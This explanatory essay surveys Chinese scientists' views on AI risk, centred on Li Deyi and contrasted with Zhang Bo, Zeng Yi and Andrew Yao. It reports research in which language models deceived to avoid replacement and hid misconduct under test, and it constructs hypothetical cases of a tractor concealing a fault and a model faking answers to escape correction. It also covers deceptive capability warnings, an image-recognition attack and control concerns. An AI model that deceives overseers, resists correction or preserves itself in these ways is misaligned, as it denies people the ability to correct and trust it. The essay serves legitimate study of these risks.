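# Li Deyi's place in the Chinese debate on AI risk

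## Li Deyi and the Chinese debate on AI risk

Li Deyi (李德毅) is a Chinese computer scientist who works on artificial intelligence and self-driving vehicles. He is a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering and a researcher at the Chinese military's Academy of Military Sciences, and he formerly headed the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence. Since the late 2010s, some Chinese scientists have publicly worried that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe or escape human control. Li has said comparatively little about these dangers, and observers usually count him among the optimists.

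### Career and standing

Li comes from Qintong, a small town in Jiangsu province, and was 72 when Zhejiang Online (2016) published a long interview with him. His brother Li Deren and his cousin Li Dequn are also academicians, as elected members of China's two national academies are called. Li Deyi finished a doctorate in Britain in 1983 and went home to work in a field that most people then thought had poor prospects. According to the publisher's biography for Li and Du's *Artificial Intelligence with Uncertainty* (2017), he earned the doctorate at Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh and was elected to the Chinese Academy of Engineering in 1999.

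Li mainly studies uncertainty. People reason with loose words such as "warm" or "fast", while computers work with numbers. Li's best-known idea, the cloud model, converts a word into a scatter of typical and less typical values, and converts measured values back into a word. The World Robot Conference's profile *LI Deyi* connects this with his later work on vehicles. His "driving brain" is software that imitates the uncertainty in how human drivers behave, and it has steered cars and buses on real roads.

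In 2012 Li's team tested a driverless car on the expressway from Beijing to Tianjin 18 times and wrote 18 reports, logging every stop, steering movement and use of the brake. Li told Zhejiang Online that he was proud the car had managed with fairly simple radar, without an American 64-beam laser scanner on its roof, and that the press had marvelled at the wrong thing. He later worked with the bus maker Yutong on a driverless shuttle for staff at its plant in Zhengzhou.

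Li's positions are easy to get wrong because old biographies remain online. He was president of the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence in December 2016, and *A Look Inside the 2019 World AI Conference's Main Forum* (Liao, 2019) still listed him as its chairman in August 2019. Dai Qionghai held the post by July 2020, according to Tsinghua University (2020). Li has since been the association's honorary president.

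Hangzhou Dianzi University's profile *李德毅* (2019) lists Li as a major general (少将). He is an honorary professor there, so the university had some reason to get his rank right, though the same profile places his doctorate at the University of Edinburgh, and Li's own author notes omit the rank. The rank would fit the rest of his career. He has taught part-time at the National Defence University, and in January 2026 *智创未来，未来已来* ("Intelligence creates the future, and the future is here") (Li, 2026) gave his address as the Academy of Systems Engineering, part of the Academy of Military Sciences.

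### The terms, and three different worries

General AI, or AGI, is AI that can handle most kinds of intellectual problems rather than one narrow task. Li defines it in *新一代人工智能十问* ("Ten questions on new-generation AI") as AI that copes with different situations, explains and solves general problems, grows through constant learning, and may come to outperform people in one or more fields. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people in nearly all intellectual work.

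Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Loss of control (失控) means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop a system. Misalignment does not have to lead to loss of control, because operators may still be able to switch the system off. Existential risk refers to harm on the scale of human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. People could lose control of a system and suffer only limited damage.

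Participants in the Chinese debate often conflate three worries that call for different remedies. The first is misuse, where a person uses a working system to do harm, as fraudsters do with faked video. The second is the accidental failure of unreliable systems. The third is loss of control, as defined above.

Zhang Bo, a Tsinghua University computer scientist and academician, uses separate terms for deliberate abuse (滥用) and accidents (误用). According to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* (2026), an essay on three leading researchers, Zhang wants law and public scrutiny to deal with abuse, and rigorous evaluation and supervision throughout development to deal with accidents. But he also blurs the categories by describing unreliable systems as a loss of control. In a 2022 speech, he said people had expected to lose control of robots once the machines neared or passed human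 intelligence, but had already lost it while the machines were still rudimentary. He was talking about neural networks that are hard to steer and explain.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2018), a group of 16 that included Li, clearly stated the reliability problem in *人工智能的回顾与展望* ("Artificial intelligence: review and future opportunities"). They described deep learning as a kind of black box that depends too heavily on labelled data, makes poor use of logic and prior knowledge, adapts badly when its surroundings change, fails easily under deliberate attack and produces results that are hard to explain. A machine need not be cleverer than its makers to have these faults. A scientist can endorse this list without holding any view on whether superintelligence would be dangerous, so the paper is weak evidence of Li's view on that question.

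Ordinary Chinese usage adds to the confusion. The word 安全 means both safety and security. "Controllable" (可控), a common term in official documents on AI, is even less precise. In DigiChina's *Forum* on the 2026 World AI Conference, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies points out that the term may refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology.

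### Why academicians' statements matter, and how to read them

The title of academician brings a scientist close to the state. On July 8, 2026, both academies held their general assemblies in Beijing jointly with the national science awards, according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *China Honors Outstanding Scientists, Sci-Tech Innovations* (2026). *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes academics as main channels for policy ideas in China, who often also advise senior Communist Party leaders. These scientists also reach the public, and a Chinese reader with a moderate interest in AI will have heard few domestic voices with more authority on its social effects.

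The same closeness makes their words hard to interpret. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* explains that experts in China generally avoid voicing beliefs that conflict with Party guidelines, and that prominent figures occasionally repeat a message on instruction, whether or not they agree with it. But experts have considerable room to speak for themselves on subjects where the leadership has not settled on a position, and AI risk was such a subject for years. Scientists may also talk about distant dangers out of vanity, because it can mark them as members of a far-sighted global elite. This explanation is more plausible when their interest is recent and they say little of substance.

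Most of the remarks the essay draws on were in Chinese, many of them to wholly Chinese audiences, and nobody promoted them abroad. This is a good reason to doubt that Chinese statements on AI safety are a show for outsiders, as some foreign readers suspect.

Li's 2016 interview illustrates how to read such material. The interviewer opened by quoting Xi Jinping on the technological revolution and later asked about the Party's campaign against corruption. Li quoted Xi in turn and suggested that deep learning could help discipline inspectors work through their case files. He also said that people should hold AI in a little awe, and gave reasons from his own work on driving. Passages like that deserve more weight than the courtesies because the speaker is arguing from what he knows. Li's employer probably calls for some allowance too, since a researcher at a military academy may have less freedom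 than a university professor to say that a national priority is dangerous.

### The debate from the late 2010s to 2026

Singer and colleagues trace concern about catastrophic AI risk among Chinese technical experts back to at least the late 2010s, when only a small group shared it. A few experts had started thinking about very powerful machines earlier. One was Huang Tiejun, a Peking University professor who later led the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed laboratory. In 2015 he published an article on a possible "superbrain". He saw no fundamental barrier to a machine that matched or surpassed the human brain, and on the whole he looked forward to it, though he admitted that it remained to be seen whether people would meet angels or devils. The government was not focused on such risks. In July 2017 it adopted a national plan for a new generation of AI, and the field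 became a matter of state strategy.

In 2021 Huang and six co-authors published a paper on technical countermeasures for the security risks of general AI, one of the first substantial Chinese discussions of the subject. They named three sources of risk: uninterpretable models, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and "uncontrollability of consciousness". The first two fall under unreliable systems and the third under loss of control. Their remedies were a better understanding of how AI systems work, methods of alignment and control, and common standards for design, training and data.

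The outline resembles Western work of the period, but the reasoning is often loose, especially about "consciousness." In one passage, consciousness is something like the human knack for learning quickly from few examples, which the authors want machines to acquire. In another, it is the quality that leads a machine to evade its operators. The section on human values is also inconsistent. The authors first recommend evolutionary algorithms, which breed and select candidate rules over many rounds, as a feasible way to give a machine human values. A paragraph later, they call this extremely difficult and conclude that only a full emulation of the human brain would work. The paper is good evidence that Chinese researchers were taking general AI seriously by 2021, but not that they had a workable plan for making it safe.

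In the same year, the Ministry of Science and Technology published ethical norms that included a call to keep AI always under human control. Between 2021 and 2023 China also issued binding rules on recommendation algorithms, then deepfakes, then generative AI, but Singer and colleagues find that the immediate priority of these rules was "content security", meaning that machine output should not disrupt the information environment the Party manages.

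Contact with foreign scientists and governments changed the tone of the debate from 2023. Prominent Chinese researchers signed international statements on extinction risk. That November, at the Bletchley Park summit in Britain, China joined a declaration acknowledging that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. Britain and the United States used the summit to announce AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, and several Chinese groups soon wanted to become China's equivalent. In July 2024 a plenary meeting of the Party's leadership set the goal of creating a system to supervise AI safety, but did not specify which risks the system should cover.

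The result was the China AI Safety and Development Association, which debuted in February 2025 at a side event of the AI summit in Paris. It is a coalition of existing bodies, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research groups under the industry ministry. Its listed address and telephone number are Tsinghua's. Singer and colleagues think it mainly serves to represent China in talks abroad. They suspect that officials backed it more because they wanted a say in international discussions than because they feared catastrophe. Several member institutions evaluate models themselves, but the association did not appear to have a testing role like that of the British and American institutes, and its exact tie to the government was unclear.

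The association did raise the standing of people who hold that fear. Singer and colleagues connect four notable figures with its creation: Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing; Xue Lan, a policy scholar who advises the State Council; Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs; and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Li is not among them. Whatever influence he has comes through older institutions: the Academy of Engineering, the learned society he once ran, and the military research system.

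Xi himself raised the subject in July 2026, when he spoke of "loss of control" in his keynote address at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Arcesati calls this his first known mention of that risk in connection with AI specifically; in January he had given a similar warning about future technologies in general at a Politburo study session. Xi also distinguished "inherent" from "secondary" risks, which may indicate concern about flaws in the models themselves. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China notes that he called for new laws, technical monitoring of risks and emergency response mechanisms, and she expects stricter testing before release.

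Analysts disagree about how much to read into this. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group sees a subtle but meaningful change. Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end of a speech, and in Lu's account they treated model safety as a distant problem while Chinese models lagged behind American ones. Now that the gap has narrowed, Lu argues, they have to engage with other countries' worries if they want to claim global leadership. Lu leaves open whether the change is strategic or opportunistic. Arcesati is more doubtful that Xi meant by "human control" what alignment researchers mean. She points to an essay that the Party's leading theory journal, *Qiushi*, published the day before the speech. If it reflects official thinking, the term is coming to include preserving human judgement, subjectivity and power, which people could gradually lose by leaving too much to machines that work as intended.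 Li's January 2026 essay, in which he interprets anxiety about AI as unease about ourselves, is closer in spirit to that concern than to the fear of a system that nobody can switch off.

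## Li Deyi's view of machine intelligence and its dangers

Li's remark about anxiety concludes an argument he had been developing for about ten years. He treats intelligence as an ability that does not require a living body, holds that human and machine thinking have the same physical basis, and considers it natural that machines will overtake people. He expects humans and machines to become partners. He rarely discusses danger directly, and his most useful remarks on it come from his work on vehicles.

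### From awe to a definition of intelligence

In his long 2016 interview, shortly after the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, Li thought many people still underestimated what was coming. He argued that machine intelligence deserved awe because one machine's abilities can be copied to others. The child of an English scholar has to memorise vocabulary from scratch, but once one machine recognises speech with 97% accuracy, every machine can in principle do the same. A Beijing taxi driver sent to Tianjin would need at least two years to learn the city by heart, whereas Li could give a car that knowledge in perhaps two days by replacing the memory in his driving software.

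Li was not alarmed, partly because he thought machines would excel only in particular fields. He said brain science offered no concrete way to build a machine that surpassed people in everything. He expected people to become the creators, managers and users of robots, working alongside them and remaining in charge.

In "Ten questions on new-generation AI", a one-page foreword from around 2020, Li already set a higher limit for machine intelligence, allowing for general AI that outperforms people in several fields. He started from what he called a basic consensus that intelligence is the ability to learn, and to explain and solve problems, and that artificial intelligence is intelligence separated from a living body, extending human intelligence beyond it. In 2016 he had explained AI as a simulation of human consciousness and thought. The foreword left consciousness out of the definition and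 made its relation to intelligence the first of his open questions.

The other questions are mostly about design. Li asks whether general intelligence has to be strong intelligence, how a robot could carry a skill from one field into another, whether it could write its own software, and how people should maintain and upgrade it. He also asks whether such robots face the halting problem, a classic result in computing theory that no single procedure can tell, for every program, whether the program will ever finish. This is unrelated to switching a robot off. None of the ten questions is about preventing harm or keeping control, but the list is only a page long, so the omission is weak evidence of what Li thought about either.

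Li completed the separation in *论智能的困扰和释放* ("On the puzzle and release of intelligence"), a 2024 article that gives a new 33-character definition of intelligence covering both people and machines. The definition is meant to separate intelligence from consciousness, desire and emotion. Asked about corruption in the 2016 interview, Li blamed insatiable desires and added that even a scientist's thirst for knowledge can become an obsession. He did not apply this to machines, but someone who blames wrongdoing on excessive desire may well find intelligence without desire reassuring, which could explain why the separation appealed to him.

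### Four elements

*The Four Most Basic Elements In Machine Cognition* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2024), the English version of a 2023 Chinese paper, contains the longest account of Li's physical argument. It follows the history of machines from the stone knife, which is matter with a structure, to the steam engine, which adds energy, and then the thinking machine, which adds time. Every machine operates in time, but Li and his colleagues argue that a thinking machine also uses it. Their example of a machine that doesn't is the clock, which only displays the time. In a computer, a regular signal puts the operations in order, so that each step can use the result of an earlier one.

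In this theory, matter and energy are physically real, while structure and time are abstractions that minds use to describe them. Ideas, numbers and programs can exist only in something physical, such as a brain or a chip. Li also borrows the physicist Erwin Schrödinger's observation that living things stay orderly by drawing on their surroundings, which Schrödinger called feeding on negative entropy. In Li's view, computers do something similar when they turn electrical energy into ordered operations. In the January 2026 essay, he concludes that machine and human intelligence do not differ in kind.

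Li's argument proves less than he wants, because the controller in a washing machine also has matter, energy, structure and a clock. The four elements therefore cannot be used to distinguish an intelligent system from a simple one, or to judge how capable a machine might become. They do help answer one objection, that thinking requires something only living matter has. If Li is right that it does not, machines have no built-in limit keeping them below human level, and he can no longer take comfort from such a limit, as he did in 2016.

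In the abstract of Li (2026), published in May in *Physics in the 21st Century*, Li also writes that separating intelligence from the "black box" of human consciousness makes it transparent and physically explainable. Eight years earlier he had put his name to a paper that described deep learning itself as a kind of black box. The two statements are compatible only if "explainable" means something quite general. Engineers can know exactly how a chip's clock and circuits work and still be unable to say why a network with billions of learned values gave a particular answer. Anyone who has to decide whether to trust the system needs to know why it gave that answer.

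### A lifetime of thought in three seconds

Li's favourite evidence for the superiority of machines is their speed. By his account, people took 1,700 years to improve the value of π by one decimal place and another 800 to gain four more, whereas computers took about 70 years to reach a trillion places. He calls this power 暴力思维, which appears in his English texts as "violent thinking" or "machine violence thinking". He means brute-force calculation, although the phrase sounds like a warning, and he and his co-authors want people to benefit from it.

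In the 2026 essay he applies the comparison to a whole life. He takes a human life to last about 3 billion seconds, or roughly 95 years. One cycle of human thought takes somewhere between a sizeable fraction of a second and a millisecond, and a machine's cycle can be as short as a picosecond, a trillionth of a second. At the fastest human rate, the sum is:

3,000,000,000 seconds × 1,000 steps per second = 3 trillion steps

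3 trillion steps × 1 trillionth of a second per step = 3 seconds

Li writes only that a machine could do the thinking of a hundred-year life in a few seconds, but this result follows from his figures.

A picosecond per step is too fast for a processor that completes four billion cycles a second. It takes 250 picoseconds per cycle, so it would need twelve and a half minutes rather than three seconds. That difference hardly weakens Li's point. The bigger problem is what he counts as a step, because a processor performs a tiny operation in one cycle, while a brain does many things at once. According to Li's own essay, the brain has nearly 100 billion active nerve cells with about 1,000 connections each, or some 100 trillion connections. If each connection did one operation per millisecond, a lifetime would contain about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and a machine doing them one by one would need almost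 10 million years, even at a picosecond each. This estimate is no better than Li's, since most connections are idle at any moment and computers work in parallel too, but the gap between the two results shows that the answer depends almost entirely on what counts as a step.

The comparison also leaves out experience. Drivers learn about ice by driving on it, and a machine with a faster chip would still have to wait for winter to do the same. A good enough simulator can replace some of that experience. Li accepts the general point, and in the same essay he urges researchers to go beyond calculation and develop memory and physical interaction with the world, which he considers hard to reduce to computing.

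Machine speed makes human supervision harder, a point Li does not pursue. A supervisor who needs a second to react cannot check each step of a system that takes billions of steps in that second, and so has to rely on summaries, automatic alarms or limits set beforehand. Li's figures, if taken seriously, make these safeguards more important.

### Partnership, and the question of readiness

Li writes in the January essay that people have long accepted that machines are stronger than they are, and that machines surpassing them in intelligence will eventually become normal too. He places this in a "third cognitive revolution". The first came from writing and education, and the second from the last 500 years of science and technology. Machines can copy and recombine ideas almost without limit and try out millions of possibilities. Li expects that as robots take over more jobs and poverty recedes,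 people will have more room for imagination, which will make the machines more capable. He also expects people to live longer and most of them to become creators. Society's main problem will then be living in harmony with nature.

Li does not explain how the gains would reach the people whose jobs the robots take. He also assumes, without arguing for it, that a partner who becomes far more capable will remain a partner, and everything else depends on this assumption. In 2016 he explicitly had people leading the dance, but in the 2026 essay he writes of symbiosis, complementarity and joint creation without saying who leads.

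One sentence shows how Li's tone has changed. In 2016 he promised that robots would only let people live with more dignity, elegance and wisdom. Li and colleagues ended their 2024 paper with nearly the same sentence, and an exclamation mark. In January 2026 Li instead asked how people can live with more wisdom, dignity and elegance, and added self-discipline to the list. He then asked whether we are ready, and remarked that present anxiety about future AI reflects unease about ourselves, though people are also using AI to understand themselves afresh.

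Li may be right about the psychology of people's fears, though he offers no evidence either way. His claim doesn't settle whether the things they fear could happen.

In the next lines of the essay, Li writes that other living things and the universe could exist without humans, and that the forces of the universe have no necessary connection with anyone's wishes or happiness. This is a lesson in modesty rather than a prediction of extinction, though it can sound ominous out of context. The 2024 paper's introduction includes similar reflections to make the same point, reminding readers how little of reality people perceive.

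Li answers the question of readiness by saying that people remain rooted in nature and will need to adapt and develop in new ways. He proposes no safety tests for AI systems, limits on building them or oversight. These omissions are less surprising in an eight-page commentary on the history of civilisation than they would be in a policy paper. Still, Li raised the question of readiness himself, in the same essay where he predicted that machines would surpass human intelligence.

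### Safety in Li's work on vehicles

He is more concrete about cars. Li and colleagues describe how to train a driving brain in three stages under a "benchmark driver", a skilled human who sets the standard. At first the human drives and the machine learns. Then the machine drives, and the human intervenes when necessary. Finally the machine drives and learns alone, but if it performs badly it may have to go back to an earlier stage. The method includes supervision, a gradual transfer of authority and a way to take that authority back, all of which writers on AI safety recommend for more powerful systems.

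The same paper acknowledges that driverless cars may have covered millions of kilometres and still be unable to cope with unusual situations, and that they may hesitate over changing lanes or fail to give way to pedestrians. It describes the central problem as making machine driving safer, more economical and more comfortable than human driving. Li had already cited road deaths in 2016 as a reason for working on driverless vehicles. His examples of automation then also kept a person on hand: a member of staff aboard Beijing's self-driving metro trains for emergencies, and a farmer in a control room watching a hundred tractors for signs of trouble.

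The proposed standard of success is weaker than the training scheme. The authors would consider autonomous driving a success once observers cannot tell the machine from the benchmark driver. They call this an embodied Turing test, after Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether its conversation can pass for a person's. But an observer could watch for weeks without seeing the rare situation in which the two would behave differently, and the authors themselves say the difficulty lies in rare situations. A car might also pass the test by imitating a good driver's faults.

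The paper refers directly to alignment only once, and treats it as part of a machine's good education. It says that future machines will learn and carry out "value alignment" by interacting with the people who teach them, and will use feedback to correct their goals. It does not specify whose values count, or how a teacher would notice that a machine had learned the wrong ones.

These passages show that Li does not ignore safety. He takes the problem of unreliable machines seriously and has spent years trying to make one kind of machine reliable. He pays much less attention to loss of control. The 2024 paper's closest remark on the subject is that AI research does not create artificial life and that there is no sign of "the world of robots united". The rebellion Li imagines is one of robots acting together, and he can dismiss it without considering one system acting alone in pursuit of a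 badly chosen goal.

### Are machines without desires safe?

In the fourth of his "Ten questions", Li assumes that robots will not have human emotions and desires (七情六欲). He treats this as an engineering problem, asking what would drive such a machine to learn, and whether it would have any goals in learning if nothing within it sought education. He does not conclude that the machine would be safe, though without ambition or fear it might seem to have no reason to turn on anyone.

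In his later work, Li's answer is that people have to give a machine goals if it has no desires of its own. In the 2024 paper, they assign its tasks and correct the results. This raises the safety question again, because an assigned goal can influence a machine's behavior in some of the ways desire influences a person's. Suppose one of Li's robot tractors must finish a field by evening, and its software can predict what the farmer will do. If the tractor reports a fault, the farmer will stop it and the field will remain unfinished. A planner whose only goal is to finish the field could therefore rank concealing the fault above reporting it. This doesn't require a fear of being switched off, but the software must be able to foresee the interruption, have some means of preventing it, and have a goal that gives no weight to the farmer's right to interrupt.

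Today's farm machinery does not plan in this way, but Li expects machines that can learn, draw analogies, reason and create, and the argument applies to those. Other Chinese researchers had already considered machines' motives without assuming that these require human feelings. In 2021, Huang and six co-authors proposed assessing the risks of general AI by capability, motivation and behaviour, and deliberately choosing a system's motives when putting it to use.

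Such a motive could in principle affect training as well. A model that could predict how its trainers would respond to each answer might give the answers they expect, so that they leave its present goal alone. This would do little harm if the goal was the one its developers wanted, but a mistaken goal would also go uncorrected. Like the tractor, this is an invented case. The two examples show that a machine could have a reason to resist correction without having feelings about it, but they don't show how likely such behaviour is.

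Li could answer that in both cases the goal came from people, and that better teaching can improve it. He could add that machines depend on people physically. Li and colleagues point out that a cognitive machine cannot start itself, repair its hardware or reproduce, and that it shuts down when the power fails. Together with the three training stages, this makes a respectable reply. Builders should give a machine independence only as it earns it, and take the independence back when it makes mistakes.

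The reply works as long as the teacher can see the mistakes. A system that behaves well under observation and differently elsewhere would pass through all three stages. Its errors will also be harder to spot once it knows more than the teacher, which Li expects to become normal. The physical argument has a gap too. According to the same paper, machines cannot copy their hardware but can copy their software, and cutting the power to one computer does not stop a copy running on another. In 2016, Li himself had given costless copying as his main reason for holding AI in awe.

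## How Zhang Bo, Zeng Yi and Andrew Yao differ from Li

Li answers the worry about control by saying that a teacher can see a machine's mistakes and correct them. Zhang Bo thinks engineers often cannot explain the mistakes of today's systems, let alone foresee them. Zeng Yi doubts that current ways of teaching will work on superintelligence, and Andrew Yao expects capable models to deceive people.

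### Zhang Bo: hard to control while still crude

Zhang told the 2023 World AI Conference that around 2022, while ChatGPT was still in the laboratory, he asked it for the words of Tsinghua's school song and it made them up. He typed in the correct words and asked again several times, but still got nonsense. The Shanghai newspaper *Wenhui Daily* (2023) reported his conclusion that researchers must first work out what happens inside large models. The test was a little unfair, because correcting a chatbot in conversation does not retrain it, though people who correct a machine tend to assume that the correction has stuck.

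Zhang Bo has better evidence from the laboratory. *Toward the third generation of artificial intelligence* (Zhang, Zhu and Su, 2020) describes an attack on an image-recognition network. The network correctly classified a photograph of the Alps with 94.39% confidence. In ten rounds of calculation, the team produced a faint pattern of noise designed to mislead the network and added it to the photograph. A person could not see the difference, but the network classified the altered photograph as a dog with 99.99% confidence.

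The authors blame the way such networks learn. A network learns fragments that recur in its training pictures without learning the parts that make up an object. One unit in another network responded most strongly to a patch of a bird's head. Altered pictures of people, beer bottles and horses also activated this unit, and the network classified them as birds.

These failures explain how Zhang could say in his 2022 speech that people had already lost control of rudimentary machines. If an invisible change to the input can reverse the output, operators do not really know what the system will do next, which can be dangerous even if the machine has no plan or motive of its own.

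Zhang's remedy is third-generation AI. The first generation put human knowledge into explicit rules. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, drew on 700,000 games by masters. People could follow the reasoning of first-generation systems, but the systems handled incomplete information badly. The second generation, deep learning, replaced knowledge with data. Zhang and his co-authors want to use knowledge and data together, along with better algorithms and more computing power. In one of their designs, a lower layer processes sights and sounds while an upper layer reasons with symbols and guides the lower one. To recognise a dog, the system would detect legs, a head and a tail, and put them together.

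Another design keeps everything inside a neural network and adds knowledge during training. Training normally adjusts a network to reduce its errors on a task. The authors add a second penalty:

total loss = task error + λ × L(φ(x), s)

φ(x) is the network's internal description of an input x, such as a picture, and s is a set of humanly understandable topics drawn from accompanying text. L measures the mismatch between the two, and λ sets how heavily that mismatch counts. The network therefore has to solve the task using features that a person could name.

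This was a research programme rather than a finished technology, and Zhang and his co-authors admitted that new attacks soon break most defences against doctored inputs. They also argued that neither generation alone could reach real human intelligence. In 2023, Zhang said that ChatGPT showed sparks of general AI because it could handle many tasks in open-ended fields, which earlier systems could not. ChatGPT came mainly out of the data-driven tradition, so AI had advanced in a way he had not forecast, without the combination he proposed. It still had the faults he had warned about.

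Third-generation AI is also mainly meant to make AI more reliable. A robust system could still reliably pursue a badly chosen goal, although a clear explanation of its reasoning would help people notice. Zhang sees a limit to what engineers can do. In remarks collected in *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, he says that a machine cannot become intelligent while obeying people completely, because it needs some freedom and initiative. He has also said that people will lose control of machines that surpass them in intelligence, and that such machines need restrictions.

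Zhang's account of the worst case is less clear. He warns of catastrophe if AI develops "subjective consciousness" (主观意识). The essay takes this to mean lasting goals, awareness of its own situation and an ability to plan, so the warning would not depend on whether machines feel anything. Taken literally, the phrase ties the danger to subjective experience, which nobody knows how to test for. Zhang has also speculated that a language model would need self-awareness to be fully aligned with people, though he considers this unnecessary because machine intelligence need not resemble ours.

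Zhang's practical advice is moderate. According to Cui's *Experts* (2022), a news report on the same 2022 conference, he wanted evaluation, supervision, and safeguards against outside attack and systems "going rogue", but he also thought the industry should have room to develop. He has since called for international cooperation on standards that serve all of humanity and allow for different moral views. Zhang is chief scientist at RealAI, a company that sells protection for AI systems, so he has a commercial interest in people taking these problems seriously. That is a reason for some caution about his broader warnings, but less about the Alps experiment, which other researchers can repeat.

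### Zeng Yi: why would superintelligence protect us?

Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, told the United Nations Security Council on July 18, 2023, that nobody had given superintelligence "any practical reasons" to protect humankind, and that finding such reasons might take decades. The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, which he directs, published the text of his briefing as *AI for the good of international peace and security* (2023).

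This shifts the burden of proof to those who, like Li, expect a lasting partnership. The argument doesn't depend on superintelligence being hostile. In a June 2023 article, *Avoiding Catastrophic Risks for Healthy Development of AI*, Zeng wrote that superintelligence might see people as people see ants, and a builder who clears a site has nothing against the ants living there. But a machine with no reason to protect people doesn't necessarily have a reason to harm them. The argument also depends on the machine having enough power to do great damage and goals that conflict with human needs. Zeng mentions competition for resources, but presents it as a common belief rather than arguing for it himself.

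Zeng wrote the article to defend two public statements. In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, called for a six-month pause in developing models more powerful than GPT-4. On May 30 the Center for AI Safety, also American, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group known for its warnings about superintelligence, lists Zeng as a signatory of both. The Chinese version of his article, in *AI会灭绝人类?* ("Will AI drive humanity extinct?") by Zeng, Chen Jie and Li Zheng, confirms that he signed the extinction statement.

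Zeng argued that near-term risks were more pressing than long-term ones, though his signatures alone might suggest the opposite. He thought people could probably manage the long-term risks if research began at once. Today's systems, in his view, process information without understanding it and make mistakes no person would make. A system that does not know what life and death are cannot recognise that an operation is about to kill people, and its operators may notice too late. At the United Nations he therefore argued that people must control all AI-enabled weapons, without being overloaded with information, and must keep the final decision on nuclear weapons. He also opposed automating diplomacy. *Artificial Intelligence*, the UN's summary of the meeting, gives AI's exploitation of human weakness as his reason for both near-term and long-term extinction risk, and omits his separate point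 about superintelligence.

If a lack of understanding is dangerous, some generality could make AI safer. A system that grasped what injury and death mean, and applied this in situations its designers had not foreseen, would avoid mistakes that a narrow tool makes because it lacks that understanding. This supports general AI up to a point, and Zeng does not oppose it as such. His slides, *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, propose moving from preventing risk to "optimizing symbiosis", and Li also likes the word "symbiosis". But a system that understands people better can also manipulate them better, so understanding makes AI safer only if the system's goals are acceptable.

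Zeng made his fullest case for putting safety before superintelligence in a January 9, 2026 interview in the Communist Party's main newspaper, *People's Daily* (2026). He described general AI as a tool with broad uses and roughly human-level ability, and superintelligence as something close to a living being, with its own consciousness and thoughts that people would struggle to follow. He warned that even a small mismatch between a superintelligence's goals and human values could become catastrophic once its abilities amplified the error. He added that it would also learn from the record of human misbehaviour on the internet.

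He pointed to research in which leading language models used deception to preserve themselves when faced with replacement, and hid misconduct when they recognised a test. He asked what people should expect of superintelligence if general AI already does this. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), which ran excerpts in February, left out this evidence, so English readers missed it. Without it, the remaining appeal to uncertainty sounds much more speculative.

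Zeng expects the usual cycle of attack, defence and evaluation to deal with problems such as leaked data and disinformation. He does not expect reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers steer its training, to work on superintelligence. He gives no detailed reason, but it follows from his description that people could not reliably judge a superintelligence's thoughts and actions because they would not understand them. He would rather have superintelligence develop its own moral intuition, empathy and altruism.

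This is the weakest part of Zeng's proposal. A model that hides misconduct during tests could presumably fake empathy in them too, and a machine with its own morality might reach conclusions people would not accept. Zeng also assumes that superintelligence will be conscious, but he does not explain why greater ability should produce consciousness. His argument about mismatched goals does not need that assumption.

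Until someone has a better method, he wants developers to treat safety as a first principle that they may not weaken for performance, and he wants countries to set up an international body with real enforcement powers. He would accept slower progress in return. According to MIRI, he said on a panel with the American senator Bernie Sanders in April 2026 that there was no scientific evidence that superintelligence could be kept safe enough to rule out catastrophe, and no practical way to do it.

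### Andrew Yao: systems without guarantees

Yao argues from the theory of computation, the field in which he won the Turing Award in 2000. Born in Shanghai, he moved to the United States in 1967 and returned to China in 2004 to join Tsinghua. *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* (Jin, 2025) reports that in July 2025 he said general AI was arriving faster than expected and that AI safety, unlike traditional algorithm design, had no theoretical guarantees.

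A programmer can prove that a sorting algorithm will work on every list, but nobody has a comparable proof that a large trained network will behave well in every situation. Developers therefore rely on tests, and even a million successful tests don't guarantee what the system will do in the next case.

Deception would make those tests less informative. According to MIRI, Yao warned that large models will start deceiving people when they are clever enough, and he wanted more attention paid to existential risks. MIRI cites a *South China Morning Post* report of June 24, 2025, whose headline refers only to a "Chinese AI expert". The warning fits Yao's other public work. A month later, he took part in a meeting in Shanghai on AI deception, where scientists issued a statement that some existing systems already showed the ability and tendency to undermine their creators' safety efforts.

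Yao's warning, as MIRI reports it, omits a step, because an intelligent model also needs a goal that deception would serve. Training can unintentionally give it one by rewarding the model more for hiding a failure than for admitting it.

The Shanghai meeting was part of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which Yao founded in October 2023 with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) lists five dialogues, in Oxford, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. In Beijing in March 2024, the scientists proposed red lines against AI systems that copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators, help build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. Zeng signed the first three statements. Neither Li nor Zhang Bo signed any of them, though the chief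 executive of Zhang Bo's company RealAI signed the Beijing one.

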